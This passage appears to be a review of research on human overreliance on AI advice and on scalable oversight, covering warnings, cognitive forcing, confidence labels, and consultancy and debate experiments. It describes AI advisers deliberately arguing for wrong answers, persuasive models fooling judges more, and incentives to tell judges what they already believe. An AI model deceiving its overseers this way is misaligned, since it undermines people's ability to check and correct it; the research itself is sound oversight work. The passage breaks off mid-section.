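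*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) shows the benefit of including correct advice. The 917 participants answered questions about short online videos, which they could watch or skip. Some had only the videos, some also had an accurate AI assistant, and some had an assistant that was accurate for two rounds but wrong in over 90% of cases in the third.

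Among people who had not watched the relevant part of a video, the accurate assistant raised the share of right answers by 27 to 35 percentage points, and the deceptive one lowered it by 29 to 32. The gain and the loss are about the same size, so relying on the assistant without watching would improve people's scores if it were right more than about half the time. An experiment with only the deceptive assistant would have shown only the loss. The comparison is not exact, because people chose whether to watch, and those who skipped a video with an assistant may differ from those who skipped it without one.

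Confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 in all three groups, including the one without AI, whereas it had risen sharply in the film experiments. The videos may have given everyone enough information to feel sure of an answer, while people asked about a film they only half remembered had little to go on until the AI replied. Large rises in confidence may therefore occur mainly when people are aware that they know very little.

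## Tests of warnings, explanations, confidence scores and forced first answers

To discourage overreliance, designers can warn people that the AI makes mistakes, show its reasons or its confidence, or make people answer before they see the advice. Any of these might make people follow wrong advice less often, but people may then follow correct advice less often too.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects for three interventions. They recruited 400 people online and excluded three who failed attention checks. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test, with five options each, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, earning a small bonus for right answers both times.

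The researchers prepared the advice beforehand and randomly chose whether a person got good or bad advice on each question. On the logic questions, the advice was right about half the time. For the jars, the advice ranged from far too low to far too high.

### Three changes to a chatbot's advice

The control group saw a direct recommendation and a few sentences of explanation. The other groups saw the same kind of advice with one change.

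The first group saw a disclaimer asking them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem, because the chatbot might not know the full context. The wording was the same whether the advice was right or wrong.

The second group saw colours marking the words the model was uncertain about. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and gives each one a probability. Bo and colleagues coloured a token red if its probability was below about 37% and pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. Participants knew that the colours meant uncertainty, but not how the researchers had calculated it.

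The third group had to work out the recommendation themselves. On the logic questions, the advice gave reasons for an option without naming it. For the jars, it gave the steps of the estimate except the last calculation.

The table covers only cases where the first answer differed from the advice. Overreliance is the share of bad advice that people followed, including when they swapped one wrong option for another. Under-reliance is the share of good advice that they did not follow. For the jars, advice counted as good if following it would have improved the person's estimate, and people counted as following it if they moved more than halfway towards it.

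| Group | Logic: overreliance | Logic: under-reliance | Jars: overreliance | Jars: under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Hidden answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

All three interventions reduced overreliance on both tasks, though chance could explain some of the smaller drops. On the logic questions, the drops for highlighting and the hidden answer were statistically reliable, and the drop for the disclaimer was borderline. On the jar task, only the drop for the hidden answer was statistically reliable.

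Hiding the answer reduced people's use of good advice the most. People who had to finish the calculation followed good and bad advice about the jars equally often, 45% of the time. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, hiding the answer raised under-reliance from 9% to 33%. Many people may have decided that it was not worth doing the arithmetic to use the advice.

People also rated their confidence before and after the advice. On the logic questions, across all groups, confidence rose more when people wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than when they made the right choice. Within single groups, only the highlighting group reliably showed this pattern. The disclaimer group was the only one whose confidence rose less after following wrong advice than after following right advice. For the jars, only the hidden-answer group gained more confidence after right choices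 than after wrong ones, and that difference disappeared among people who had followed the advice.

### Why less overreliance may not help

An intervention can reduce overreliance without improving people's judgment, as highlighting did on the logic questions. The control group followed 66% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice, while the highlighting group followed 52% and 38%. The colours were based on token probability, which reflects how predictable the wording is and is a poor guide to whether the argument is sound. They therefore gave people a reason to doubt good advice as well as bad.

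Refusing right advice also loses more points than refusing wrong advice saves. When right advice differs from a person's first answer, that answer must be wrong, so every refusal loses a point. Refusing wrong advice saves a point only if the first answer was right, and participants got just 36.0% of the logic questions right on their own. With advice, they got 46.1% right, and no intervention reliably changed the score. Someone who copied every recommendation would have scored about 50%, and someone who always knew whether to trust the AI or themselves would have scored 62.1%.

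Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that people followed both equally often. The disclaimer raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 on the logic questions, the only reliable improvement in the experiment.

That result is fragile. The researchers tested the ratio 12 times, once for each of three interventions on the logic questions and at three thresholds for each intervention on the jars. They did not correct for the number of tests, so one p-value of 0.04 is not surprising. The disclaimer also did not indicate which advice was wrong, so it could only help by making people check more carefully, yet people who saw it spent about as long on the advice as the control group did.

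The ratio also has a weakness, because it can rise when people become more reluctant to follow advice. On the logic questions, the control group's sensitivity, the signal-detection measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, was 0.26. If people with that sensitivity followed only 20% of the right advice, they would follow about 13.5% of the wrong advice. The ratio would be about 1.5, although they would be no better at spotting errors.

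All four groups, including the control group, answered alone first, so the results show what a disclaimer or highlighting adds for people who have already thought about the question.

### An instruction to stay sceptical

A warning at the start of a task may have even less effect than a disclaimer beside each answer. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked 131 people to sort 216 images into two categories, first alone and then, on another day, with advice they believed came from an AI. Some people judged whether images of faces and objects were real or AI-generated, and others sorted abstract shapes by rules they had to work out from examples. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks, before returning to 90%.

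Half of the participants read that the AI was very good but could make some errors, and that they should use its classifications. The other half read the same information, plus advice to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. They also read that errors could be obvious to humans and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest.

The researchers expected the sceptical instruction to help but concluded that it made performance worse, a stronger claim than their data support. With the AI's help, sensitivity in sorting the images rose by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other, and the plausible ranges overlap heavily. The clearest difference was on images with correct advice, where the sceptical group gained about 0.13 less. On images with wrong advice, it may have lost slightly less. While the AI was declining, the sceptical group did no worse than the other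 (1.4 against 1.3).

The two groups changed their answers almost equally often. When the advice differed from their answer in the first session, the sceptical group adopted it 74.4% of the time if it was right and 34.3% if it was wrong. The other group's figures were 74.1% and 34.8%. The instruction seems to have had very little effect, perhaps because both groups knew the AI could make errors.

People's reported trust fell and their distrust rose only after the AI's advice dropped below 75% accuracy, and neither recovered when the advice improved. Their performance with the AI did return to its earlier level, so they were using the advice much as before while saying they trusted it less. A designer who tested a warning by asking people how much they trusted the AI could easily mistake a drop in reported trust for a change in behaviour.

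### Making people answer first

Changing when people see the advice is a stronger remedy. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt quick judgments. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

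Buçinca and colleagues' experiment had 199 participants after exclusions. In one forcing design, people had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers analysed the three designs as one group, then tested them separately and found no reliable differences among them. They compared the pooled results with those from two ordinary designs, which showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and with those of people who had no AI.

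| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people would still have done much better on those meals without the AI. Across all the meals, forcing raised the share of right choices by only one percentage point, which could be due to chance, because people lost nearly as much by ignoring good suggestions as they gained by resisting bad ones. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that people found the right ingredient after correct suggestions about 72% of the time in the ordinary designs and about 67% in the forcing designs.

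People with the forcing designs followed wrong suggestions 16 percentage points less often and right ones only about five points less often, so they became more selective as well as more reluctant to follow the AI. The benefit did not show up in their total scores because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been wrong half the time, the same behaviour would have raised their scores by about seven points.

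The researchers also found that people who liked and trusted their system more did worse when it was wrong. An organisation that chooses a design based on staff preferences might therefore pick the one that misleads them most.

Later evidence on forcing is mixed. Raees and Papangelis list it among the interventions with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, especially among people low in need for cognition, who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar difference, but only for the full task. On the meals where the AI was wrong, both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient, but only people high in need for cognition also became reliably better at choosing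 the best replacement.

### Explanations and evidence

Explanations are meant to let people check the AI's reasoning, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested this using mistakes that a real model made. Participants either judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 law school admission questions. Each group had about 100 people. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions.

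Some participants saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlighted phrases. For law questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had prepared for the option the model chose, whether or not that option was right.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the model's answer and confidence score, and 88% when an explanation was added. Explanations did not reliably improve on confidence scores alone in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, which the averages don't show.

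On the book reviews, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could spot those errors on their own, and everyone was told after each review whether they had been right, so they may have learned to discount the model. In another condition, people saw the case for the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure. They agreed with its unsure answers less often but did not score higher, because it is easier to doubt an answer than to find a better one.

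Experiments with language models have produced similar results. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers in a large preregistered experiment. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. That would explain why an argument for a law school answer doesn't help much, since checking it means working through the question again.

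People might find it easier to check AI advice if they can read the evidence themselves. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a true-or-false verdict from a language model and two documents they could open on the same screen. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. People then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

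| Group | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Verdict explained | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Uncertainty explained | 71.4% | 32.1% |

People who saw an explanation of the verdict used both right and wrong verdicts slightly more, and people who saw an explanation of the uncertainty used both slightly less. These differences were small enough to be chance.

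Almost everyone read some of the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. But explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. People were more likely to open all the documents when they got no explanation (83%) than when they got one (55% to 57%).

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people judge the AI's verdicts successfully. That is plausible, but their experiment cannot confirm it because every group had the evidence. A test would need a group without the documents or, as in some studies of people who rate AI output, a group with evidence and no verdict. Choosing more research was also an easy way to avoid a mistake, since nobody had to do the research. Another 2026 study, *AI, Take the Wheel*, reports a similar result on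 a different task, where explanations referring to specific evidence in a question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

### Confidence that people believe

Unlike a disclaimer, a confidence score can vary with the quality of the advice. If the score is high when the AI is right and low when the AI is wrong, people can use it to decide whether to accept an answer they cannot check. A badly calibrated score, which does not match how often the AI is right, can lead them to accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

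Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested AI confidence labels with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. People chose one of five answers, saw a simulated AI's suggestion labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then revise their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label was well calibrated on eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), poorly calibrated on seven (high for a wrong answer or low for a right one), and medium on the other five.

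Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with well-calibrated labels and by two points on those with badly calibrated ones. After wrong advice, people gave up a right answer 0.46 times as often as they kept it when the label was high, and 0.14 times as often when it was low. After a wrong first answer, they refused right advice 0.53 times as often as they accepted it when the label was high, and about 6 times as often when it was low. Low labels therefore protected people from some wrong advice but led them to reject most of the right advice.

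This comparison does not show that people can detect good calibration. The same 184 people saw both kinds of label on different puzzles. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label pointed the right way on eight and the wrong way on seven. People seem to have trusted high labels and distrusted low ones throughout, which helped them only where the labels were right. To find out whether people learn to ignore bad labels, researchers would have to give one group a well-calibrated AI and another a badly calibrated one. The puzzles also came in the same order for everyone, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the gap.

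People in Warren's experiment also used the model's verdict more often when the model was certain (62.6% of the time) than when it was uncertain (46.5%). The researchers had balanced the claims so that the model was right equally often in both cases.

### Better judgment or more reluctance

Sensitivity distinguishes interventions that improved people's judgment from those that only made them more or less willing to follow advice. The table shows the rates for people with and without each intervention, and the sensitivity calculated from them. Sensitivity is comparable only within an experiment, because Warren's participants gave no first answer and the tasks differed in difficulty.

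| Intervention | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer, logic | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | 0.26 → 0.70 |
| Disclaimer, jars | 80% → 74% | 61% → 53% | 0.56 → 0.57 |
| Highlighting, logic | 66% → 52% | 56% → 38% | 0.26 → 0.36 |
| Highlighting, jars | 80% → 80% | 61% → 58% | 0.56 → 0.64 |
| Hidden answer, logic | 66% → 58% | 56% → 37% | 0.26 → 0.53 |
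| Hidden answer, jars | 80% → 45% | 61% → 45% | 0.56 → 0 |
| Sceptical instruction | 74% → 74% | 35% → 34% | 1.04 → 1.06 |
| Verdict explained | 73% → 76% | 36% → 39% | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| Uncertainty explained | 73% → 71% | 36% → 32% | 0.98 → 1.03 |

Highlighting on the logic questions and the disclaimer on the jars mainly made people more reluctant to follow the advice. The sceptical instruction and the two kinds of explanation changed almost nothing. Hiding the answer may have helped people judge the logic questions, but it removed their ability to tell good advice from bad on the jars. The disclaimer produced the largest gain in the table on the logic questions, but that result comes from about 170 answers per group and did not recur on the jars.

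The evidence that forcing improved judgment is stronger. The same calculation, applied to rough estimates from the meal experiment, shows sensitivity rising from about 0.2 to 0.5. Confidence labels can also improve judgment, but only to the extent that they are accurate, because people follow them whether or not they are. None of these gains is as large as the one Shaw and Nave obtained with payment and immediate feedback.

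## Judges advised by an AI that may argue for the wrong answer

Disclaimers and confidence scores are meant to help people who can only accept or reject the AI's advice. Researchers who study scalable oversight also want to know whether people can find the right answer by questioning the adviser. They usually test this with a method called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer the researchers have assigned to it. The assigned answer is wrong in half the cases, and a person decides whether to believe the adviser.

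### How consultancy works

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced the format in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using hard questions about science fiction stories. The judge, the person who decides the answer, never sees the story. General knowledge does not help with an invented plot, and in 91% of their debates the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

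First, the judge reads the question and two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and estimates how likely each is to be right. The researchers randomly assign one answer to the consultant. The consultant, who can read the whole story, writes up to 1,500 characters in favour of that answer, including up to 500 of quotations. The software marks real quotations, so a consultant can pick misleading passages but cannot pass off invented ones as verified. The judge replies with questions and a new estimate, then either ends the session or accepts a small penalty for another round. The consultant has to keep to the assigned side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the instructions explicitly forbid the AI to concede.

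With equal numbers of right and wrong consultants, the judge's score depends on two rates:

Judge accuracy = ½ × (share believed when right) + ½ × (1 − share believed when wrong)

If a judge believes every consultant, both rates are 100% and the judge scores 50%. A judge who believes none also scores 50%. Any higher score means the judge could, to some extent, tell right consultants from wrong ones.

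The even split gives researchers as many cases of wrong advice as of right advice. Michael and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for it. If human raters can't tell true answers from convincing ones, training an AI on their ratings rewards answers that only sound true. A consultant assigned the wrong answer represents an AI that has learned to be convincing regardless of the truth, so Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of this training.

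### One adviser or two

Consultancy began as a baseline for debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two advisers argue for opposite answers in front of the same judge, and each can attack the other's claims and quote passages the other left out. Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

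Michael and colleagues wanted to know how debate would work with very capable advisers, so they mainly used people, most from New York University's debate team, as stand-ins for future AI systems. They also ran sessions with GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then used the same kind of question with AI advisers only. To make the advisers more persuasive, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another copy of the model rated most convincing.

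| Experiment | Advisers | Judges | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges did about ten points better with debate in two of the three comparisons. In the third, with GPT-4 as the adviser, they did about equally well with both formats. Khan's 60% for people with no adviser comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so it is only a rough baseline for the 47 questions in the main test.

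Judges responded very differently to human and GPT-4 consultants, which the overall consultancy scores don't show. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judges 40% of the time. The overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges believed human consultants with the right answer about 88% of the time. GPT-4 fooled the judges only 13% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but judges also rejected its answer 26% of the time when it was right. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges often caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie, or got it to make a good case for the other side. An honest consultant has no similarly easy way to prove that it is hiding nothing.

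Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong advice more often than the judges did, but the tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and only the judges knew that their adviser might be arguing for a wrong answer. Knowing this did not make the judges good at the task. Michael and colleagues scored them on the probability they gave to the right answer, minus a penalty for each extra round. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1. Judges of human consultants did worse than that, averaging −1.24, while judges of human debates did slightly better, averaging −0.89.

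### Why judges believe wrong consultants

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong decisions by human judges in their main test. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. A wrong consultant could quote passages that seemed to support its answer and avoid the ones that refuted it. If no contrary passage turned up, the judge couldn't tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it. Only 14% of the errors involved a judge going along with a consultant who had offered no plausible evidence.

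Most of these errors therefore differ from those of Skitka's students, who could have checked the gauges and didn't. The judges did ask questions, but their questions didn't uncover the error. Even an ideal user would believe some consultants arguing for the wrong answer if the decisive passage never came up.

This also explains why more skilful consultants are a problem. Khan and colleagues varied the consultants' skill by changing the model and the number of drafts it could choose from, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge them. The more often consultants convinced the judge, the less accurate the judge was. In the formula above, extra persuasiveness is harmless if it raises both rates equally, but the consultants gained more when they were wrong. Khan and colleagues think that training had already made the models good at arguing for right answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong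 ones. In debate, however, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

The judges in that analysis were AI models, but Khan and colleagues also tested weaker advisers on people, who found them less persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo. The earlier comparison of human and AI consultants is consistent with these results, since judges scored lower when advised by the better liars.

Judges of science fiction questions have no prior opinions to defend, so *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19 on people who either accepted the scientific consensus or doubted it. Across 448 sessions of each kind, debate again led to more accurate judgments than consultancy. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after a session, confidence rose by 20.0% with a consultant and 9.9% with a debate. A consultant can therefore do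 harm by making people more confident in a wrong answer they already held, which a measure like the switch fraction would miss.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier developer using debate or similar scalable oversight protocols in production.

### When the AI chooses its own side

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. But nobody tells a deployed chatbot to defend the wrong answer half the time, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on human ratings may well be right in more than 50% of cases.

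How much judges gain from scrutinizing advice depends on how often the advice is wrong. The judges of human consultants believed right ones about 88% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time. At the same rates, with a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 85%, five percentage points less than someone who believed everything. They would score higher than that person only if the consultant was right less than about 83% of the time. Judges would probably trust a more accurate consultant more, which would narrow the gap but also lead them to accept more of its errors.

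In open consultancy, the AI decides which answer to defend. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, introduced the term in 2024. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of it with weaker language models as judges, not people. The consultant picked the right answer for 88% of questions about a text that the judge could not see, 84% of questions without a text and 71% of questions that included images. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would get these scores, compared with 50% if the consultant were assigned the right answer half the time.

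Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one AI chooses its side and a second one argues against it. On every kind of task, judges agreed with the AI's choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. Judges in open debate were much more accurate when the AI had chosen wrongly but less accurate when it had chosen correctly, so neither format was consistently better overall. Most of the interventions on human users also improved accuracy when the AI was wrong and reduced it when the AI was right.

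In Roger's version, developers also train the AI on how convincing the judge finds it, a step Kenton and colleagues left out. Roger argues that open consultancy is too easy to beat without this training.

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*, object to judging these methods by accuracy. Current models are mostly truthful, so a weak judge who accepts a strong model's answer will outscore one who follows any elaborate procedure, even though accepting answers is not supervision. The accuracy of consultancy also depends on an assumption about which side the AI would take.

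The proposed agent score difference measures how much an AI gains by telling the truth. It is the reward the AI gets for defending the true answer minus the reward it gets for defending the false one, where the reward depends on how probable the judge finds the answer afterwards. Michael's results allow a rough version of this, using how often the judges chose the consultant's answer. They chose human consultants' answers about 88% of the time when the answers were true and 40% when they were false. For GPT-4, the figures were 74% and 13%. Both did better when defending the truth, and the difference was larger for GPT-4.

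This measure doesn't require guessing how often a deployed AI will be wrong, which is an advantage when deciding how to train one. It is much less informative about how often people will be misled. Sudhir and colleagues also note that an AI rewarded for winning has an incentive to argue for whatever the judge already believes.

### A chatbot that is right three times in four

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested open consultancy on people in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", which is about what most chatbot users know.

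In their first study, 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had tested GPT-3.5 on all the questions beforehand, and they gave each participant three it had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly. Participants first gave a probability for each option, then chatted with the model for as long as they liked and gave new probabilities. They could not search the web. The instructions suggested ways to expose the model's errors, such as resetting the conversation and asking again, because it tended to repeat its earlier mistakes.

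Recchia and colleagues used log-odds to measure changes in belief. A probability p has odds of p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and 75% has odds of 3 and log-odds of about 1.10. The scale is useful because going from 90% to 99% takes much stronger evidence than going from 50% to 59%, although both are increases of nine percentage points.

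On average, belief in the AI's answer rose by 1.51 when the answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 82% in the first case and about 69% in the second. If they knew only that the AI was right three times in four, they should have gone to 75% in both cases. Participants' belief rose more than that when the AI was right and less when it was wrong, so talking to it helped them somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but they still usually ended up believing the wrong answers.

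Participants were right on 55% of the questions before the chat and 71% after it. The AI alone scored 75%, a four-point gap that chance would not easily explain. The AI's original answer was wrong on 192 questions, and Recchia and colleagues counted 72 conversations in which people still reached the right answer. People therefore accepted a wrong answer about 63% of the time. The overall score implies that they accepted a right one about 82% of the time. In total they overrode the AI about 175 times, and about 103 of those overrides were mistakes.

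Not all of the 72 successes were genuine. In 20 of them, the AI switched to supporting the right answer during the chat. Four people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, six had learned nothing useful, one already knew the answer and one broke the rules by asking an outside source. In the other 40, people caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against an AI that was consistently wrong or good at lying.

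### Arguments for both answers

Half of the participants read the AI's argument for each option before they started chatting, which is close to a single-round debate. Reading the arguments made people more cautious. Their belief in the AI's original answer rose by 1.07 on average, compared with 1.60 for participants who saw no arguments.

On the questions the AI got wrong, people who read both arguments were more accurate than the other group, and the difference was statistically significant. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. Across all questions, the group that read the arguments scored 73% and the other group 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

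The two findings are compatible. The AI's answer was wrong on only one question in four, so if the arguments raised accuracy by 16 points on those questions and had no effect on the others, overall accuracy would rise by only four points. With four questions per person, the study could easily miss a gain of that size. Unlike Kenton's AI judges, the participants did not seem to lose accuracy on the questions that the AI had got right.

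A bonus made no difference either, but it gave people a much less direct reason to be careful than Shaw and Nave's payment and feedback did. Half of the participants knew they could earn £6 if an AI that imitated their questioning became at least ten points more accurate, and nobody earned it.

### Twenty minutes of online research

In the first study, people could check the AI's answers only against its other output. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, gave each 48 questions over several weeks, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one on the web. The freelancers could not use other AI tools. GPT-4 supplied a written answer to every question, and 36 of the 48 answers were correct.

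In one question, participants chose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single word, and GPT-4 chose the one with the word it translated as "crying" over the one with the word it translated as "screaming." Participants could look up both words in an online dictionary. Half of them also received six research questions, each with a priority, that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For this translation, the first was about the exact meanings of the two words.

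The research questions did not help. People who had them scored 73%, and people who didn't scored 74%. In the first wave of participants, the group with the research questions did reliably worse. Legal, medical and Lojban experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only 28 of the 72 suggestions likely to send a non-expert in a useful direction. The lists also seem to have made people less willing to believe GPT-4 when it was right, without making them more sceptical when it was wrong.

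More worryingly, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research than when they had just read it, even when it was wrong. They gave their probabilities before seeing the answer, after reading it and again after the research. Confidence in GPT-4's answers also rose during the research in the second wave, whose members earned $15 for each question they got right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who confirms one true detail in a wrong answer may come to trust the whole answer.

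That is a reasonable reading, but the questions themselves could produce the same pattern. GPT-4 may have got these 12 wrong because the easily found sources are misleading, in which case an unbiased person who spent 20 minutes with those sources would also drift towards the wrong answer. Comparing how people do on the same 12 questions when they research them without seeing GPT-4's answer would separate the two explanations.

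Recchia and colleagues had a group of ten people work without the AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people with AI help, so seeing GPT-4's answers neither helped nor hurt much overall. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone with AI help, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI held the best participants back, especially as Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to this group at random.

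People with a search engine scored 73%, GPT-4 scored 75%, and people with both scored no better. If the mistakes made by people with a search engine and by GPT-4 had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only about 7% of the questions, and someone good at judging which was right could have scored far higher. The mistakes probably overlapped a good deal, since some questions are hard for everybody.

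Recchia and colleagues argue that an AI's answer can influence judges who haven't seen it, because they may guess what it would be. For example, someone deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own goals may start out inclined to believe it because it is usually right about other things. They call this an implicit consultancy effect and want researchers to test whether scalable oversight methods such as debate still work on judges who start with such a belief. As of 2025, they knew of no published experiment in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

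### An earlier and more hopeful result

Their interest in the subject came partly from a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. On tests of factual knowledge and reading comprehension, people who chatted with an imperfect model did better than either the model alone or people without it. Participants said they had cross-examined the model, which suggested that ordinary people could get reliable answers from an unreliable AI.

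Recchia and colleagues found from the transcripts that, on the factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On the reading questions, the length of the conversation made no difference.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that on the factual questions, people often answered by themselves when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't, rather than cross-examining it. If cross-examination had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to go with more right answers.

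People who answer the questions they are certain of and copy the model on the rest can do better than either they or the model would alone, without anyone detecting an error in the model's reasoning. Suppose a person is certain of the answer to 20 questions in 100, and the model is right on 75% of every kind of question. The person gets those 20 right, copies the model on the other 80 and gets 60 of them right, for a total of 80, five points more than the model alone. If a later model is right 95% of the time, the same person scores 96, a gain of one point. The benefit comes from things that people know and the model doesn't, so it shrinks as models learn more. Recchia and colleagues chose questions on which their participants knew very little, and the benefit disappeared.

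The message counts are weaker evidence for this account than they look. Nobody assigned people to long or short conversations, and people presumably talk longer about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. Cross-examination could therefore have helped on the hard questions and still been associated with lower scores.

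## Fact-checkers helped by an assistant that is sometimes wrong

Recchia's freelancers grew more confident in GPT-4's answers while they researched them, perhaps because they had already read its conclusions. A designer could withhold the conclusion and show people only what the AI found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They had an AI fact-checker research sentences from a chatbot's answers and varied how much of its work people could see, from a list of search results to a full argument with a verdict and a confidence score.

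### Checking a chatbot's sentences

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one, from an answer about why some lakes are green, states that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict was treated as correct.

The evaluators were recruited online and had no particular skill at fact-checking. They had to decide whether each sentence was accurate, and could search the web.

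The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Jain and colleagues trained on demonstrations by skilled raters. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they showed about each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence, which was a fairly good guide to how often the AI was right.

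Overall, the AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual people working alone were right on 75.1%.

### Why people got only the doubtful sentences

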